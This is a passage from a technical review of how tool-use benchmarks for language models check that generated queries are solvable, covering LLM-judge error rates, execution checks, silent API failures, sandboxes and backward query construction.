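How the researchers chose the tasks may explain both results. A language model wrote the tasks for the unaltered servers, and the researchers kept only those that seemed solvable there. Any change to a server, forwards or backwards, could then make the tasks fit it less well, so some of the lost points may reflect that rather than a general weakness in adapting to updates.

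Liu and colleagues bundled their 123 servers into a package so that later users of the benchmark get the same versions. They had already excluded servers that need access keys, which makes the package easier to run but leaves out many commercial services. The remote services that the packaged code calls, and the data behind them, can still change, so the builder has to repeat the screening for those services before each new round of tests.

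## Checking that the listed APIs can answer the query

An API can work and still be unable to answer the query it is paired with. Benchmark builders therefore compare each generated query with its API list, usually with simple rules first and then with an LLM judge. Neither step needs new API calls, so both are practical for tens of thousands of queries.

### Rules for names and arguments

ChatGPT had to name the APIs for each ToolBench query it wrote, so a program could compare its choices with the APIs in the prompt. Qin and colleagues discarded any query for which ChatGPT had named an API that wasn't in the prompt. They report that nearly 200,000 queries passed, but not how many failed.

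Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) filtered the result further for *SEAL*, a testbed that puts five function-calling benchmarks into a common format. They took ToolBench's largest group of training queries, 72,783 in all, along with the records of ChatGPT's attempts to answer them. They removed a query if any of these applied:

- ChatGPT gave up on it.
- No API in the pool matched it, for instance because ChatGPT had invented the function's name.
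- The attempt called a function that was not in the pool.
- The program could not parse the arguments of a call.

This left 40,399 queries, or 56%. They involve 8,684 APIs, about half of ToolBench's total.

Most of these filters are simple text checks, but the one that removes queries ChatGPT gave up on depends on how well ChatGPT performed. ToolBench let ChatGPT call a function named "Finish by Giving Up" when the APIs could not complete a request after several attempts. A model may also give up on a feasible query because it planned badly or an API was temporarily down. The remaining queries are ones that a 2023 model could finish, so they are probably easier than the ones Kim and colleagues removed.

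Kim and colleagues don't say how many queries each filter removed, but they estimate that ChatGPT failed to produce a valid output for about 40% of ToolBench's queries. If the same share failed in this group, failed attempts would account for roughly 29,000 of the 32,384 removals, and invented names and broken arguments would account for few of them.

Other evidence suggests that ChatGPT rarely gets names wrong. Iskander and colleagues checked their two datasets for invalid function and parameter names, by hand and with a program. They found none and dropped the criterion. But they judged almost a third of ToolBench's test queries infeasible, a more common fault that the rules did little to detect.

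One of the examples that Qin and colleagues put in ChatGPT's prompt has a query that its listed APIs cannot fully answer. The user is planning a surprise birthday party and wants random words as possible themes, news articles about party trends and details of local hotels. The available APIs provide motivational quotes, random words, news (including cricket news) and chemical elements. The example lists three of these as relevant, one for random words and two for news. All three exist, so the query would pass the rule about invented APIs, but none of them can find hotels.

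Human experts wrote that example, and Qin and colleagues describe such examples as ideal. ChatGPT was therefore learning from at least one query that the APIs listed with it could only partly answer.

### Three definitions of "solvable"

Catching the missing hotels requires reading the query and understanding what each API does. Researchers often give this job to a language model, but their instructions vary.

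ToolEval, ToolBench's scoring program, has the broadest definition of a solvable query, since one potentially helpful tool can be enough. A query is unsolvable if all the APIs are irrelevant or if the query contains invalid information, such as an invalid email address.

For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues told their judges to return "Solvable" if the available tools were enough to solve the query, and "Unsolvable" if the query gave invalid information or left out something necessary, such as the restaurant's name in a request for directions.

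Iskander and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether any subset of the APIs could provide all the information requested in the query. Their prompt allows values to be missing from the query. In its worked example, a user wants tomorrow's weather in Lisbon and an itinerary. The query doesn't give tomorrow's date or the length of the trip, but the correct answer is still "Yes", because one function provides weather and another prepares itineraries.

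Small changes to a request for the library's opening hours are enough to separate the three definitions. The API list is the same as before, with `find_book` and `get_opening_hours`:

| Query | ToolEval: one tool may help | StableToolBench: tools and details suffice | Iskander and colleagues: tools suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How late is Northgate open on Thursday? | Solvable | Solvable | Solvable |
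| How late is my library open on Thursday? | Solvable | Unsolvable | Solvable |
| How late is Northgate open on Thursday, and can you reserve *Middlemarch* for me there? | Solvable | Unsolvable | Unsolvable |

The birthday query is solvable under ToolEval's definition too, since the random words might help.

Two of the definitions require the judge to reject invalid information. This helps the judge catch an email address with no @ sign, but not a request that names a Riverside branch the library doesn't have.

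ToolEval's broad definition also affects how it scores models. Suppose a model gives Northgate's Thursday hours and admits that it can't reserve the book. If the judge has labeled the query solvable, this answer fails under ToolEval's rules, because the tools returned valid information and the answer doesn't completely resolve the request. If the judge has labeled the query unsolvable, a refusal passes. The same reply can therefore pass or fail depending on the query's label, which is unrelated to the model.

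If a query is solvable but its APIs return nothing useful, the rules let a model give up and still pass once it has tried them all. A model that gives up after a few calls fails.

### StableToolBench's vote

The vote that cut ToolBench's test set from 1,100 queries to 765 was among three models: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.

The vote kept 79% of single-tool queries but only 58% of those that combine several tools. For example, 163 of 200 queries remained in one single-tool group, compared with 106 of 200 in one multi-tool group. This makes sense, because a query that asks for more things has more chances to include something impossible. Removing more of the multi-tool queries also makes the benchmark a little simpler, since their share of the test set fell from 45% to 38%.

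According to the paper, a query counted as solvable when "more than two models" judged it solvable, which with three models means all of them. On the project's website, however, Guo and colleagues describe majority voting, which needs only two.

Three people labelled 100 questions about solvability to check the judges' accuracy. Claude 2 agreed with the human labels on 71%, Gemini Pro on 82%, GPT-4 Turbo on 80%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ToolEval, on 65%. With only 100 questions, each figure could easily be off by eight or nine points, so the gap between Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo doesn't show that either is more accurate.

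These scores are also less impressive than they look. About 67% of the test queries that Iskander and colleagues annotated were feasible. If the 100 questions had the same mix, a judge that always answered "Solvable" would have scored about 67%, better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and only slightly worse than Claude 2.

Guo and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the vote itself. If the three judges made their mistakes independently, you could work it out by adding up the ways in which at least two of them can be right:

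```
all three right          0.71 × 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.466
only GPT-4 Turbo wrong   0.71 × 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.116
only Gemini Pro wrong    0.71 × 0.18 × 0.80 = 0.102
only Claude 2 wrong      0.29 × 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.190
                                      total ≈ 0.87
```

A majority would then be right about 87% of the time, five points better than the best single judge.

But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. All three models read the same API descriptions, and a vague or misleading one could mislead all three. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo missed every question that Gemini Pro missed, plus two more, and Claude 2 missed all of those, plus nine others. Each model's score would match what Guo and colleagues measured, but the majority would be right only 80% of the time. That is no better than GPT-4 Turbo alone, and voting would take three times as many model queries.

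The same arithmetic suggests that the judges decided by majority rather than unanimous vote. If they were independent, and equally accurate on feasible and infeasible queries, they would all approve a feasible query only 47% of the time. A unanimous vote would then have kept at most about 512 of the 1,100 queries, but 765 were kept. A unanimous vote could still have kept that many if the judges agreed with each other far more often than chance would predict, or leaned towards "Solvable".

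Either way, the vote looks lenient. StableToolBench's definition requires both sufficient tools and sufficient detail. Iskander and colleagues found that 32.7% of the test queries they annotated were unsolvable and 27.6% lacked specificity, so between 40% and 67% would meet both requirements, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The vote kept 70%. The comparison is rough because the annotators covered only part of the test set and may have been stricter about missing details, but StableToolBench's 765 queries probably include quite a few that people would reject.

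### One judge's mistakes, counted

To estimate how many infeasible queries will get through, a benchmark builder needs to know how often the judge is wrong in each direction, not just its overall accuracy. Iskander and colleagues provide enough information to calculate these error rates.

They compared ChatGPT's verdicts on solvability with human labels for 50 queries from ToolBench's training set. Since the aim was to find faulty queries, they treated an infeasible query as a positive result. Precision is then the share of rejected queries that really were infeasible, which was 0.70. Recall is the share of infeasible queries that the judge caught, which was 0.78. Accuracy was 0.90. Only one set of whole numbers fits all three:

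| | Judge rejected it | Judge kept it |
|---|---:|---:|
| People judged it infeasible | 7 | 2 |
| People judged it feasible | 3 | 38 |

The judge rejected seven of the nine infeasible queries and three of the 41 feasible ones, making five errors in total. Accepting every query would have produced nine errors, for an accuracy of 82%.

At the same rates, the judge would reject 200 of 1,000 queries, including 60 feasible ones. Of the 800 it kept, 40 would be infeasible. Filtering would therefore reduce the share of infeasible queries from 18% to 5% while removing about 7% of the feasible ones, which is a good tradeoff for a training set.

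If the judge made mistakes at the same rates on ToolBench's test set, where a third of the queries were infeasible, it would keep about 697 of every 1,000 queries, and 73 of those would be infeasible. That is about one in ten, twice the share in the filtered training set. A builder who wants to know what share of a filtered benchmark's queries are infeasible therefore has to label a sample of them instead of relying on a judge's published scores.

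These estimates are also uncertain because they depend on few infeasible queries. Catching seven of nine is compatible with a true catch rate from about 45% to 94%. On 50 queries from ToolAlpaca, a smaller dataset with APIs that ChatGPT helped to document, the judge's scores imply that it caught only three of six infeasible queries.

Iskander and colleagues then ran the judge on the full training sets. It rejected 18.2% of ToolBench's 125,000 queries and 12.7% of ToolAlpaca's 4,200. The ToolBench figure includes feasible queries that the judge wrongly rejected and leaves out infeasible ones that it missed. Correcting for both using the rates in the sample gives an infeasible share of about 16%.

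### When the verdict changes between runs

Because ToolEval judges solvability during scoring, its mistakes can differ from one model to the next. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 200 ToolBench queries with two methods, three times each. With chain of thought, the model works through a query in a single line of reasoning. With depth-first search, it can go back and try another route when one fails. The choice of method has no bearing on whether the APIs can fulfil a query, so the number of solvable queries should have been the same every time. These were the results, with the pass rate as a percentage and everything else as a number of queries:

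| Method and run | Solvable | Unsolvable | Unsure | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of thought, 1 | 168 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 33.0 |
| Chain of thought, 2 | 165 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 31.5 |
| Chain of thought, 3 | 151 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Depth-first search, 1 | 116 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 50.5 |
| Depth-first search, 2 | 122 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 46.5 |
| Depth-first search, 3 | 132 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 55.0 |

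In their first runs, depth-first search produced fewer solved answers than chain of thought (17 versus 19) but had a higher pass rate (50.5% versus 33.0%). The judge labelled 68 queries unsolvable for depth-first search and 23 for chain of thought. According to Guo and colleagues, unsolvable queries pass automatically, so the 45 extra ones are more than enough to explain the 35 extra passes.

In every run with depth-first search, the judge called fewer queries solvable than in any run with chain of thought, so random variation doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Something about the model's attempt may have influenced the judge's verdict on the query, but Guo and colleagues don't investigate this.

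Qin and colleagues took a majority vote over at least four ChatGPT verdicts for each answer, and the resulting pass or fail agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of LLM judges for tool calling, criticises this kind of evidence that a judge is reliable, because ToolLLM and several later benchmarks report one overall figure from a small sample without varying task difficulty. An overall figure can hide a weak step, such as judging solvability, which the same family of judge got right only 65% of the time in Guo and colleagues' test.

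StableToolBench's fixed set avoids this problem. Some of its queries may be infeasible, but every model faces the same ones.

### Are newer judges better?

All the judges so far are models from 2023 and 2024. Some later studies have tested newer models, but none repeats the earlier tests exactly.

In the closest comparison, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing tools the tasks needed. They told nine models to check whether each task was feasible before starting and to reply "STOP" if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 caught 87% of the infeasible tasks from StableToolBench, while ChatGPT caught 78% in Iskander and colleagues' much smaller sample.

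GPT-5.5 did worse on other benchmarks, going ahead with an average of 23.5% of the infeasible tasks across four of them and 35.5% of those from τ-bench. The worst model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 73.9%.

How a builder uses a model also affects how often it attempts infeasible tasks. Cheng and colleagues tried splitting the work between a planner model, which first breaks down the task and works out what it requires, and an executor model, which makes the calls. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% of the infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but only 2.6% when it was the planner and GPT-OSS-120B was the executor.

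Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that replied "STOP" to everything would have scored 0%, the best possible score. Before using such a pair to filter queries, a benchmark builder would need to know how many feasible queries it rejects.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *PREPING*, a method that lets an agent practise on tasks it invents before it meets real users. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, discards the practice tasks that turn out to be infeasible. Three people labelled each of 100 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with theirs.

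They report a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 88.9%, but these figures can't be compared with those of Iskander and colleagues because here a feasible task is the positive result. The percentages imply that the judge accepted 52 tasks, of which four were infeasible, and rejected 48, of which six were feasible. It caught 42 of the 46 infeasible tasks, or 91%. Its overall accuracy was 90%, the same as ChatGPT's on the ToolBench sample, but this test was harder because accepting every task would have been right only 54% of the time.

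DeepSeek-V3.2 also had a big advantage because its input included the results of an agent's attempt at the task. One practice task asked the agent to add the song with ID 555 to a playlist. The judge could identify this as infeasible because the app's response showed that no such song existed. A judge given only the API list could not have determined this. The 91% therefore reflects both reading and execution, and is little guide to how well a newer model can do by reading alone.

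Even a useful judge may reject many good tasks. For *Firefly* (2026), a method of generating tool-use data from real APIs, people reviewed 50 tasks that a judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The reviewers found that 78% of the accepted tasks and 38% of the rejected ones were clear, had a single defensible answer and had the correct label.

Scoring each task's solvability, instead of asking for a yes or no, lets builders choose how strict the check is. *MCP-Bench* (2025), which is built on MCP servers, discards generated tasks that score below 9 out of 10 for solvability, and people then inspect the tasks. A threshold that high should let fewer infeasible tasks through, but it will also reject more feasible ones.

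### Queries that are infeasible on purpose

When a benchmark includes infeasible queries deliberately, the feasibility check has to catch the feasible ones instead.

BFCL has a category called irrelevance, in which none of the available functions fits the request. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in this category. The functions are often so unrelated to the request that the mismatch is obvious. BFCL also checks only whether the model makes a call, so a model that invents an answer gets the same credit as one that says it can't help.

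*When2Call* gives the model four options: answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it can't answer. Ross and colleagues started with requests that people had written for BFCL. They first removed those that a knowledgeable model could answer without tools, so that a direct answer would always be made up. They then used Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, to produce up to three items from each remaining request:

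- **Call a tool.** The request stays as it was, and the correct choice is BFCL's reference call.
- **Ask a follow-up question.** Mixtral rewrites the request to leave out one required detail. Ross and colleagues did this only for tools with at least two required parameters, since a request with its only detail missing would be nearly empty.
- **Say that it can't answer.** Mixtral writes a new request on the same subject that the tool can't fulfil. For example, a user might ask for students' grades when the tool only looks up student records.

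Of the 3,652 test items, 1,295 require a tool call, 1,062 a follow-up question and 1,295 an admission that the model can't answer. Separating these cases avoids the disagreement between the three definitions of "solvable", because a query with a missing detail and one with no suitable tool have different correct responses.

Ross and colleagues tested eight openly available models from 2024, which chose correctly only 43% to 51% of the time. The models were especially unlikely to respond that they couldn't answer. When an item offered no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still called one 67% of the time. Training on similar items helped. An 8-billion-parameter model that Ross and colleagues trained this way got 70% right and chose a non-existent tool only 1.2% of the time.

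A request written to be close to a tool's purpose but just beyond what the tool can do may turn out to be feasible, which is also what went wrong in ToolScan's offset example. Mixtral based each new request on one tool, but most of the test items offer at least two, so another tool might be able to fulfil it.

Cheng and colleagues change the API list but not the request. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 complete tasks from four existing benchmarks, and noted which tools each model used. If every successful run used a tool, they assumed it was essential and removed it. In the library example, every model would call `get_opening_hours` to find out how late Northgate is open, and no model could answer without that function.

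Two people checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. Eight of the other 15 could still be completed with another tool. In one case, the method had removed a dictionary, which all three models had chosen, but left a search engine and a wiki. In two other cases, the user's request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up.

The check covered only what the remaining tools could do. Models sometimes got the right answer without them, and GPT-5.5 did so on 223 of the 1,036 tasks. Cheng and colleagues looked at 100 such answers from the models they tested and found that in 91 the model hadn't called any required tools. They suggest that the models may have memorised answers from the public benchmarks. Some questions may also have been answerable from general knowledge, a problem Ross and colleagues tried to avoid by removing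 requests that didn't need a tool.

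## Running the calls to see whether they return useful data

Running the calls can reveal that the town has no Riverside branch, which a feasibility judge can't tell from the API list. This check requires the builder to have the calls as well as the query. In ToolScan, for example, GPT-4 wrote both.

### The check, step by step

Builders implement the check in different ways. A full version would take each call in turn and do the following:

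1. Parse the call, which means splitting the text into a function name and its arguments.
2. Fill in any argument whose value comes from an earlier response.
3. Compare the call with the API list. The function has to exist, every required argument has to be there, and each value needs the right type. If the schema permits only certain values, the call has to use one of them.
4. Run the call.
5. Sort the response into one of four groups: a failure (such as a timeout), an error message inside a reply that claims success, an empty result, or data.
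6. Save the data for later calls and move on to the next one.
7. After the last call, judge whether the data answer the query.

A program can do the first four steps by itself. Step 5 requires some knowledge of the API, because services report errors in different ways, and step 7 requires a person or an LLM judge.

Kokane and colleagues start with much the same steps when they test models on ToolScan. A program checks each call's format, then its function name, argument names and types, and runs the call only if it finds no error.

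A call that fails at step 1 or 3 is itself faulty, and the builder can ask for a corrected call before giving up on the query. A call that times out at step 4 is worth retrying later.

### A query that needs two calls

Suppose a generated query asks which branch of the library has *Middlemarch* on the shelf, and how late that branch is open on Thursday. The calls and responses might look like this:

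```
find_book(title="Middlemarch")
  -> {"copies": [{"branch": "Harbour",   "on_shelf": false},
                 {"branch": "Northgate", "on_shelf": true}]}

get_opening_hours(branch="Northgate", day="Thursday")
  -> {"opens": "09:00", "closes": "20:00"}
```

The branch in the second call comes from the first response. Harbour is first in the list but has lent its copy out, so the program has to pick the copy that is on the shelf. Both responses contain data, and together they answer the query: Northgate, until 8 pm.

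Now suppose the query asks for *The Orchard Cartographer*, a title that the language model invented:

```
find_book(title="The Orchard Cartographer")
  -> {"copies": []}
```

This call is as valid as the one for *Middlemarch*, but its response contains no branch to pass to the second call, so that call can't run and the check rejects the query.

That only works if the program uses the first response. A model that writes both calls in advance has to fill in the branch argument and may guess Northgate. The second call would then return 20:00, and a check of only the last response would accept a query about a book that doesn't exist.

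An error message can also be mistaken for data. Web services attach a numeric code to each reply, and 200 means success. If the library's program responds to a call about Riverside with code 200 and the text "No such branch", a check that reads only the code will accept it. Searching the text for phrases like "not found" catches some of these errors but introduces other mistakes, as StableToolBench's keyword search did.

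Even real data may not answer the query. If `find_book` matches titles loosely, it might return a study guide to *Middlemarch* when the library doesn't own the novel, an error that only step 7 would catch.

### APIGen's three checks

*ToolScan* doesn't report how many queries each check removed. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) does, for a much larger project also run at Salesforce. APIGen produces training data, not a benchmark, but each item also contains a query, a list of APIs and the calls that should fulfil the query.

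APIGen started with ToolBench's 16,464 APIs and kept 3,539, about a fifth. It dropped APIs that took no parameters, had badly parsed documentation or returned errors, and then added 134 Python functions. It tested the APIs partly through StableToolBench's server, which can simulate a reply when the real API fails. The paper doesn't say whether the simulator was turned off, so some dead APIs may have passed the test.

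A language model then received a few APIs and some example items, and wrote new queries and the calls to answer them. The prompt for one type of query asked for "specific, plausible values for each parameter". This request has the same weakness as ToolBench's request for random values.

Each item went through three checks:

- The format check is a program that covers steps 1 and 3. It rejects an item if it can't extract the query and the calls, or if a call uses a function or argument that isn't in the API list.
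- The execution check runs the calls. It rejects items whose calls fail, and records the reason, such as a timeout, an invalid parameter or an argument of the wrong type.
- The semantic check covers step 7. Another language model reads the query, the available functions, the calls and the results, and decides whether they fit together.

Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 items from each of four open models. The percentages below are shares of all the items from that model:

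| Model that wrote the items | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 10.8% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 34.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.5% | 31.6% | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.2% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 2.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 84.1% |

The counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to only 39,000, so its percentages may be slightly off.

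Losses varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the largest, lost 16% of its items, while DeepSeek-Coder lost 66%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would presumably make fewer format and type errors, but understanding the schema better wouldn't help them know which books a library owns.

The table also shows that calls can run without an error and still fail the semantic check. Of the items whose calls ran without an error, the semantic check rejected 34% for Mixtral-8x7B and 6% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat. A builder who stopped after the execution check would have kept all the rejected items.

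A faulty call can make an item fail even when its query is feasible, so none of the percentages is the share of infeasible queries. Liu and colleagues discarded the query along with the faulty call, which is reasonable when another query is so easy to generate.

The semantic check is probably weak at catching empty results. According to the paper, it should remove items whose calls succeed but "produce meaningless results due to infeasible queries", but the published example prompt is less clear about this. The prompt lists five grounds for rejection, such as the wrong number of calls or results that don't match the function's purpose, and none mentions an empty result. Its main consideration is whether the calls reflect the query's intentions. A sensible call for *The Orchard Cartographer* does, so the checker might well accept it.

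Mistakes of this sort can spread, because APIGen adds accepted items to the pool of examples for later prompts.

Three people inspected 600 items from the released dataset and found problems in 28, or 4.7%. At that rate, about 2,800 of the 60,000 released items would have a fault. The inspectors checked whether the parameter values were accurate and the number of calls was appropriate. Liu and colleagues don't mention whether the inspectors also looked for unhelpful results, so the share of items that don't work in practice could be higher. The inspectors saw only accepted items, so it is unknown how often good items were rejected.

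There is some evidence that the checks removed the right items. When Liu and colleagues returned items that had failed the execution or semantic check to the training data, the resulting models scored lower on BFCL, and the score of the smaller of their two models fell more. The rejected items were evidently worse as a group, but many could still have been sound.

### How BFCL checks calls

BFCL began with two ways of scoring a model's calls, and the difference between them also matters for checking queries. One is to compare syntax trees. A program parses the call into a tree, with the function at the top and the arguments below it:

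```
get_opening_hours
  |-- branch: "Northgate"
  |-- day:    "Thursday"
```

The program then checks whether the function name is right, the required parameters are present and the values have suitable types. If a model puts the day parameter before the branch parameter, or adds extra spaces, the syntax tree stays the same. Comparing the raw text would wrongly mark such calls as different.

This method is fast and needs no access to the APIs, so Patil and colleagues can apply it to thousands of functions. Salesforce, in announcing an audio version of BFCL that it built with the Berkeley team, called it "still the gold standard for zero-shot calls", meaning calls a model writes without seeing worked examples.

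But a syntax tree doesn't show whether the things named in a call exist. If the reference answer and the model's call both name a Riverside branch that doesn't exist, the trees still match and the model gets full marks. A benchmark can therefore contain queries that would return nothing without this showing in its scores.

The other method was to run the calls and check that they worked and returned the expected results. This would reveal any reference call to a closed API or a non-existent branch.

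BFCL's maintainers no longer score these executable categories. Their release notes for July 2025, copied on SourceForge (2025), include the line "Retire Executable Categories from Leaderboard", with no reason. The guide to their software, PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, was still consistent with this in the March 2026 version. It describes detailed score tables for live, non-live and multi-turn tests, but none for executable ones. ("Live" refers to queries that users contributed, not to live APIs.)

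The upkeep may have been the reason. The executable tests relied on outside services, and anyone running them needed the right accounts. NVIDIA's *Agentic Benchmarks*, a guide to running such tests, lists subscriptions for Yahoo Finance, Amazon product data and COVID-19 figures, among others, plus separate keys for exchange rates, films and map coordinates. According to the January 2025 release notes, also on SourceForge (2025), the maintainers had updated the reference answers for web APIs, and the software would now skip the executable categories for users without keys.

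Other organisations still run some of the retired tests. A British government test suite, documented in UK Government BEIS's *BFCL*, supports only the simplest executable category. Its developers updated that category in February 2026. Two scores labelled BFCL may therefore come from entirely different methods.

### Calls that succeed but leave something out

A response can contain real, relevant data and still be misleading because some of the data is missing. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. They define a silent failure as a call that appears successful but returns incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without adequate notice to the model or the user. For example, a database might hold 10,000 matching records but return only the first 1,000, which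 the model then presents as all of them.

They sampled 63 main tools, mostly biological databases, with more than 285 associated functions. An AI agent read each tool's documentation, release notes and bug reports, looking for inconsistencies that might cause a silent failure. It then wrote queries to test each suspicion. Another agent answered the queries using ToolUniverse, and the first agent judged the results. If a test showed the suspected failure, they ran four more queries aimed at it. Otherwise, they ran two more.

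Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases from 15 of the main tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures, or 46%. They report only these reviewed results, so there are no comparable figures for the other 48 tools.

The most common problems were:

| Problem | Occurrences |
|---|---:|
| Missing data or fields | 38 |
| Search, filtering or ranking | 20 |
| A function missing altogether | 8 |
| Mismatched, incorrect or ambiguous data | 6 |
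| The agent misread the response | 5 |
| Poor error handling or a false report of success | 4 |

Most of the failures began before the model received anything. The researchers traced 52 to the APIs, which often offered less than the database's own website, and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects ToolUniverse to the APIs.

Failure rates varied by tool. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, failed 75% of its test cases. BV-BRC and AMPSphere failed 67%, ChIP-Atlas 57%, and CTIS, KEGG and Reactome 53% each. These rates are rough because each tool had an average of 13 test cases.

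They also don't mean that about half of all ToolUniverse calls fail silently. The audit is better evidence of how silent failures happen than of how often they happen, because every test case targeted a suspected weakness. Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions are not representative. The choice of the 15 tools may also have raised the rate. They describe the choice as random in one place, and in another as based on documented candidate failures that they could investigate in detail.

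Several of their examples would pass an execution check. BiGG Models is a database of computer models of metabolism. Its API returns a record for the model iRC1080 with an empty organism field, although the website displays the organism elsewhere. A generated query asking which organism the model represents would run and return plenty of data, but not the organism.

The search in ChIP-Atlas, which covers how proteins bind to DNA, returns similar matches instead of exact ones. In one test, it couldn't distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it. A benchmark builder who turned its response into a reference answer could mark correct answers wrong.

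A builder can catch the missing organism by checking for the specific field the query asks about, instead of for any data. A truncated list is harder to spot, because the first 1,000 records look like a complete set. The builder would have to compare its length with a total from the API, if it provides one, or with the website.

### When an empty result is the right answer

Suppose the query is "Does the Eastfield branch have *Middlemarch*?" and the call returns an empty list. Either Eastfield has no copy, which answers the query, or the town has no Eastfield branch.

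Two more calls can show whether the empty list is a correct answer. If the same search finds the book at Northgate, and a search for another title finds a copy at Eastfield, then both the book and the branch exist. The empty list then means that Eastfield doesn't have the book, so the builder can keep the query. Generated datasets often have too many APIs to design such calls by hand, so builders usually leave the decision to an LLM judge, as in APIGen, or to a rule that rejects every empty result.

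Such a rule removes every query whose correct answer is "none", so the benchmark can't test whether a model reports an empty result honestly or makes something up. A made-up answer would matter a great deal to a real user.

Simulated tools can avoid this problem because the builder decides what exists. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to invent tools and simulate their responses. A simulated tool can use a record of the current situation, such as which seats on a flight are free. If none are left, the simulator should reply "no seat available", and a checker can compare that reply with the record.

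The simulator gave the right response in 97% of 698 tests, which included calls with missing arguments, calls that contradicted the record and calls that should succeed. There is no separate figure for correct replies of "none". When a valid call concerns something the record doesn't cover, the simulator makes up a realistic response. An empty result is therefore trustworthy only for facts that the builder put in the record, and it isn't evidence about any real service.

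### When the answer changes every day

A query about an exchange rate can pass an execution check, but a stored answer to it soon goes out of date.

APIGen avoids the problem of changing results by storing only the calls as the reference answer. The correct call for the weather in Palo Alto stays the same when the weather changes. BFCL's syntax-tree comparison has the same advantage. But comparing against a stored call doesn't detect when the API has closed or the data have disappeared, so a model can keep scoring full marks for a call that no longer works.

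A reference plan that runs alongside the model, as in *LiveMCP-101*, avoids this problem but needs extra calls for every test.

BFCL still uses some changing data. Its newer web search category sends queries to a live search service, for which users need a key. Search results can change from one day to the next, so scores from different dates may not be fully comparable.

Kokane and colleagues ran each call several times to allow for inconsistent servers. If a server fails once and then works, the second attempt keeps the query from being discarded. A few attempts within the same minute won't show that an answer changes daily, so a builder also has to run the calls again days or weeks later and compare the results. Queries with stable results can keep a stored answer, and the others need a stored call or a plan.

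### When a call sends, buys or deletes something

So far, running a call has been harmless. But checking ten thousand queries that send emails would send ten thousand emails.

Even retrying a failed call is risky. A shop's API may accept an order and then time out before confirming it, so a second attempt would buy the item again.

Some benchmarks, such as *MCP-AgentBench*, leave out functions that affect the outside world. Benchmarks that include such functions need a sandbox, an isolated environment where calls have no outside effect. τ-bench, for example, uses a database of invented customers. BFCL's third version added multi-turn conversations, and Salesforce notes that it scores these by the state of the system after the calls.

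In a sandbox, the check gains a step at each end. The program first resets the data, so that an earlier query can't interfere. It then runs the calls and compares the data before and after. If the library had a `reserve_book` function, the comparison might look like this:

```
before:  Northgate, "Middlemarch", reserved_for: none
call:    reserve_book(title="Middlemarch", branch="Northgate", user="u17")
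reply:   {"status": "reserved"}
after:   Northgate, "Middlemarch", reserved_for: u17
```

The last line is better evidence than the reply, because a faulty function can return a success message without changing anything. The comparison can also reveal unwanted changes, such as a second reservation.

Sandboxes offer limited variety because someone has to write each simulated service and fill it with data. Castellani and colleagues note that two well-known examples, ACEBench and τ²-bench, cover only eight and five broad domains. They instead use a language model to simulate the services, which allowed them to create 73,883 tools. When they tried this on 20 of ACEBench's tools, the simulator agreed with the original program on 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from the order of the checks, such as whether the user's login or the parameters are checked first. The agreement is close,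 but a builder who uses such a simulator to check queries would still get a different response for about one call in 16.

A sandbox can also lack data that the real service would have. For example, BFCL's July 2025 release notes on SourceForge include a fix for missing airport routes. When a route is missing, an ordinary request to book that flight will fail, and an execution check will reject the query because the sandbox is incomplete.

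A sandbox can also accept a query that would fail with the real airline. The airline may decline a card, demand a passport number or sell the last seat to someone else, and the sandbox may not simulate these events.

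## Writing the query after the calls have succeeded

The checks so far all look for faults in a query that a model has already written, which can waste a lot of queries. APIGen's models wrote each query before anyone ran its calls, and its checks then removed between 16% and 66% of the items. Backward construction reverses the order:

1. A model explores the tools by calling them, often using the output of one call in the next.
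2. A program records the calls that worked.
3. A model selects some of the outputs to serve as the answer.
4. The model writes a request that leads to them.

*GOAT* (2025) runs sequences of connected API calls, then writes a short sub-query to explain each call and combines the sub-queries and outputs into a single user request.

### Two calls and four possible queries

Suppose a model explores the library's functions and makes these calls:

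```
get_opening_hours(branch="Northgate", day="Thursday")
  -> {"opens": "09:00", "closes": "20:00"}

get_opening_hours(branch="Harbour", day="Thursday")
  -> {"opens": "10:00", "closes": "17:00"}
```

It could then write the query "Does Northgate or Harbour close later on Thursday?", with Northgate as the reference answer. Another model can reach that answer by making the same two calls. The first model would not have written a query about the Riverside branch, because a call about Riverside returns no hours.

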